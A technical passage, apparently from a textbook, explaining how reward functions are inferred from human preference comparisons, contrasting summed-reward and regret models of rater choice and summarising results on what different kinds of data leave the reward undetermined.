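Suppose a robot loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for each step turns the penalty into a bonus of 1. If raters compare two clips of n steps each, both sums rise by 2n and the difference between them stays the same. We therefore can't tell the penalty from the bonus using the raters' choices, although the penalty makes the robot head for the goal and the bonus makes it stay away.

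Clips of different lengths do distinguish the penalty from the bonus. If one clip reaches the goal in three steps and another in five, their sums are −3 and −5 with the penalty, so 88% of raters prefer the shorter clip. With the bonus, the sums are 3 and 5, so 12% prefer it.

The constant is harmless if every possible run from a given state has the same length, or if the task never ends, as in the café example. Otherwise it can change which behaviour is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the summed-reward model failed badly in tasks that could end early unless they added a workaround.

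Chatbot developers usually treat a whole reply as a single step, so the constant is part of the prompt's offset. If they gave each word a reward instead, a constant added to every word's reward would be a weight on length, which comparisons between replies of different lengths can identify.

### Judging by reward or by regret

Summed reward also does not account for where a clip starts and ends. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and two robots start five steps from the goal. One takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away from it. Both sums are −2, so the model predicts that raters will choose each clip equally often.

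Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes,

regret = value of the first state − (sum of rewards + value of the last state)

where each value assumes the best possible behaviour from that state on. The first robot goes from a value of −5 to −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends at −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If the log-odds equal the difference in regret, 98% of raters prefer the first robot.

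Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret reveal which policies are optimal. The argument has three steps:

1. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and positive regret otherwise. The optimal clips therefore rank above all the others.
2. If raters compare every possible pair of clips of a given length, these top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal in each state.
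3. Any reward function that fits the comparisons must produce the same top-ranked clips, and so the same optimal policies.

This works even if raters never make mistakes, but summed reward can fail in that case. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action pays 0 and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Raters who judge by summed reward always prefer a clip of a win to the safe clip, and the safe clip to a clip of a loss. Their choices are the same whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. With logit noise, choice frequencies would also carry information about the size of the prize.

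To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online to watch a delivery van move around a grid. The participants first learned the task and its payoffs in dollars. After excluding those who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss per preference | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
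| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The loss is the negative log-likelihood, and the last column converts it back to a probability. The regret model predicted the choices better but left much of the variation unexplained. Reward functions learned with it also led to near-optimal driving more often when training data were scarce. With more data, both models led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model usually did slightly better.

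The researchers added a second batch of questions to help the summed-reward model, so the choice of questions probably did not favour the regret model. However, the study covered one task in which the outcome of every action was certain, so it can't show whether people would approve of a good gamble that happened to lose, as the general regret model requires.

### What each kind of data leaves open

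Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from an expert's behaviour, is closely related to dynamic discrete choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classify what such behaviour and several kinds of comparison leave undetermined about the reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assume unlimited data, known transitions and a known discount factor. In the table, "noisy" means logit noise of known scale, and the comparisons are based on summed reward.

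| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of an expert who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of a noisy expert | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Nothing |
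| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | The scale, and in some environments more |

None of these sources reveals the reward for an event that can't happen. The fourth row also depends on very flexible questions, including ones that compare a single step with an empty clip. An empty clip has a reward of zero, so it serves the same purpose as "neither" in a one-shot question. If the questions compared only clips of equal length, the constant added to each step's reward would remain undetermined.

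Choices based on regret are less informative than choices based on summed reward in one respect. They can't reveal whether the café's equipment is worth 2 or nothing, because potential shaping leaves the regret of every action unchanged. When raters judge by summed reward, 88% of them prefer a clip of an owner closing down to a clip of a café staying closed if the equipment is worth 2, but they split evenly if it is worthless. Regret comparisons may therefore be enough to train a policy for the environment the raters saw, but not to predict what is best after the floods.

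Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. If the data leave open how reward is divided among next states, the learned reward for actions whose consequences change can have any average value. For example, data from before the floods don't show what it is like to open a café and lose it, so a learned reward function could give that event any value.

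They suggest combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. In the café model, where payoffs depend only on the current state and the action, observing owners both before and after the floods begin would give four choice probabilities. These would identify every payoff relative to staying closed, including the value of the equipment, provided the analyst still supplies the discount factor and the error distribution.
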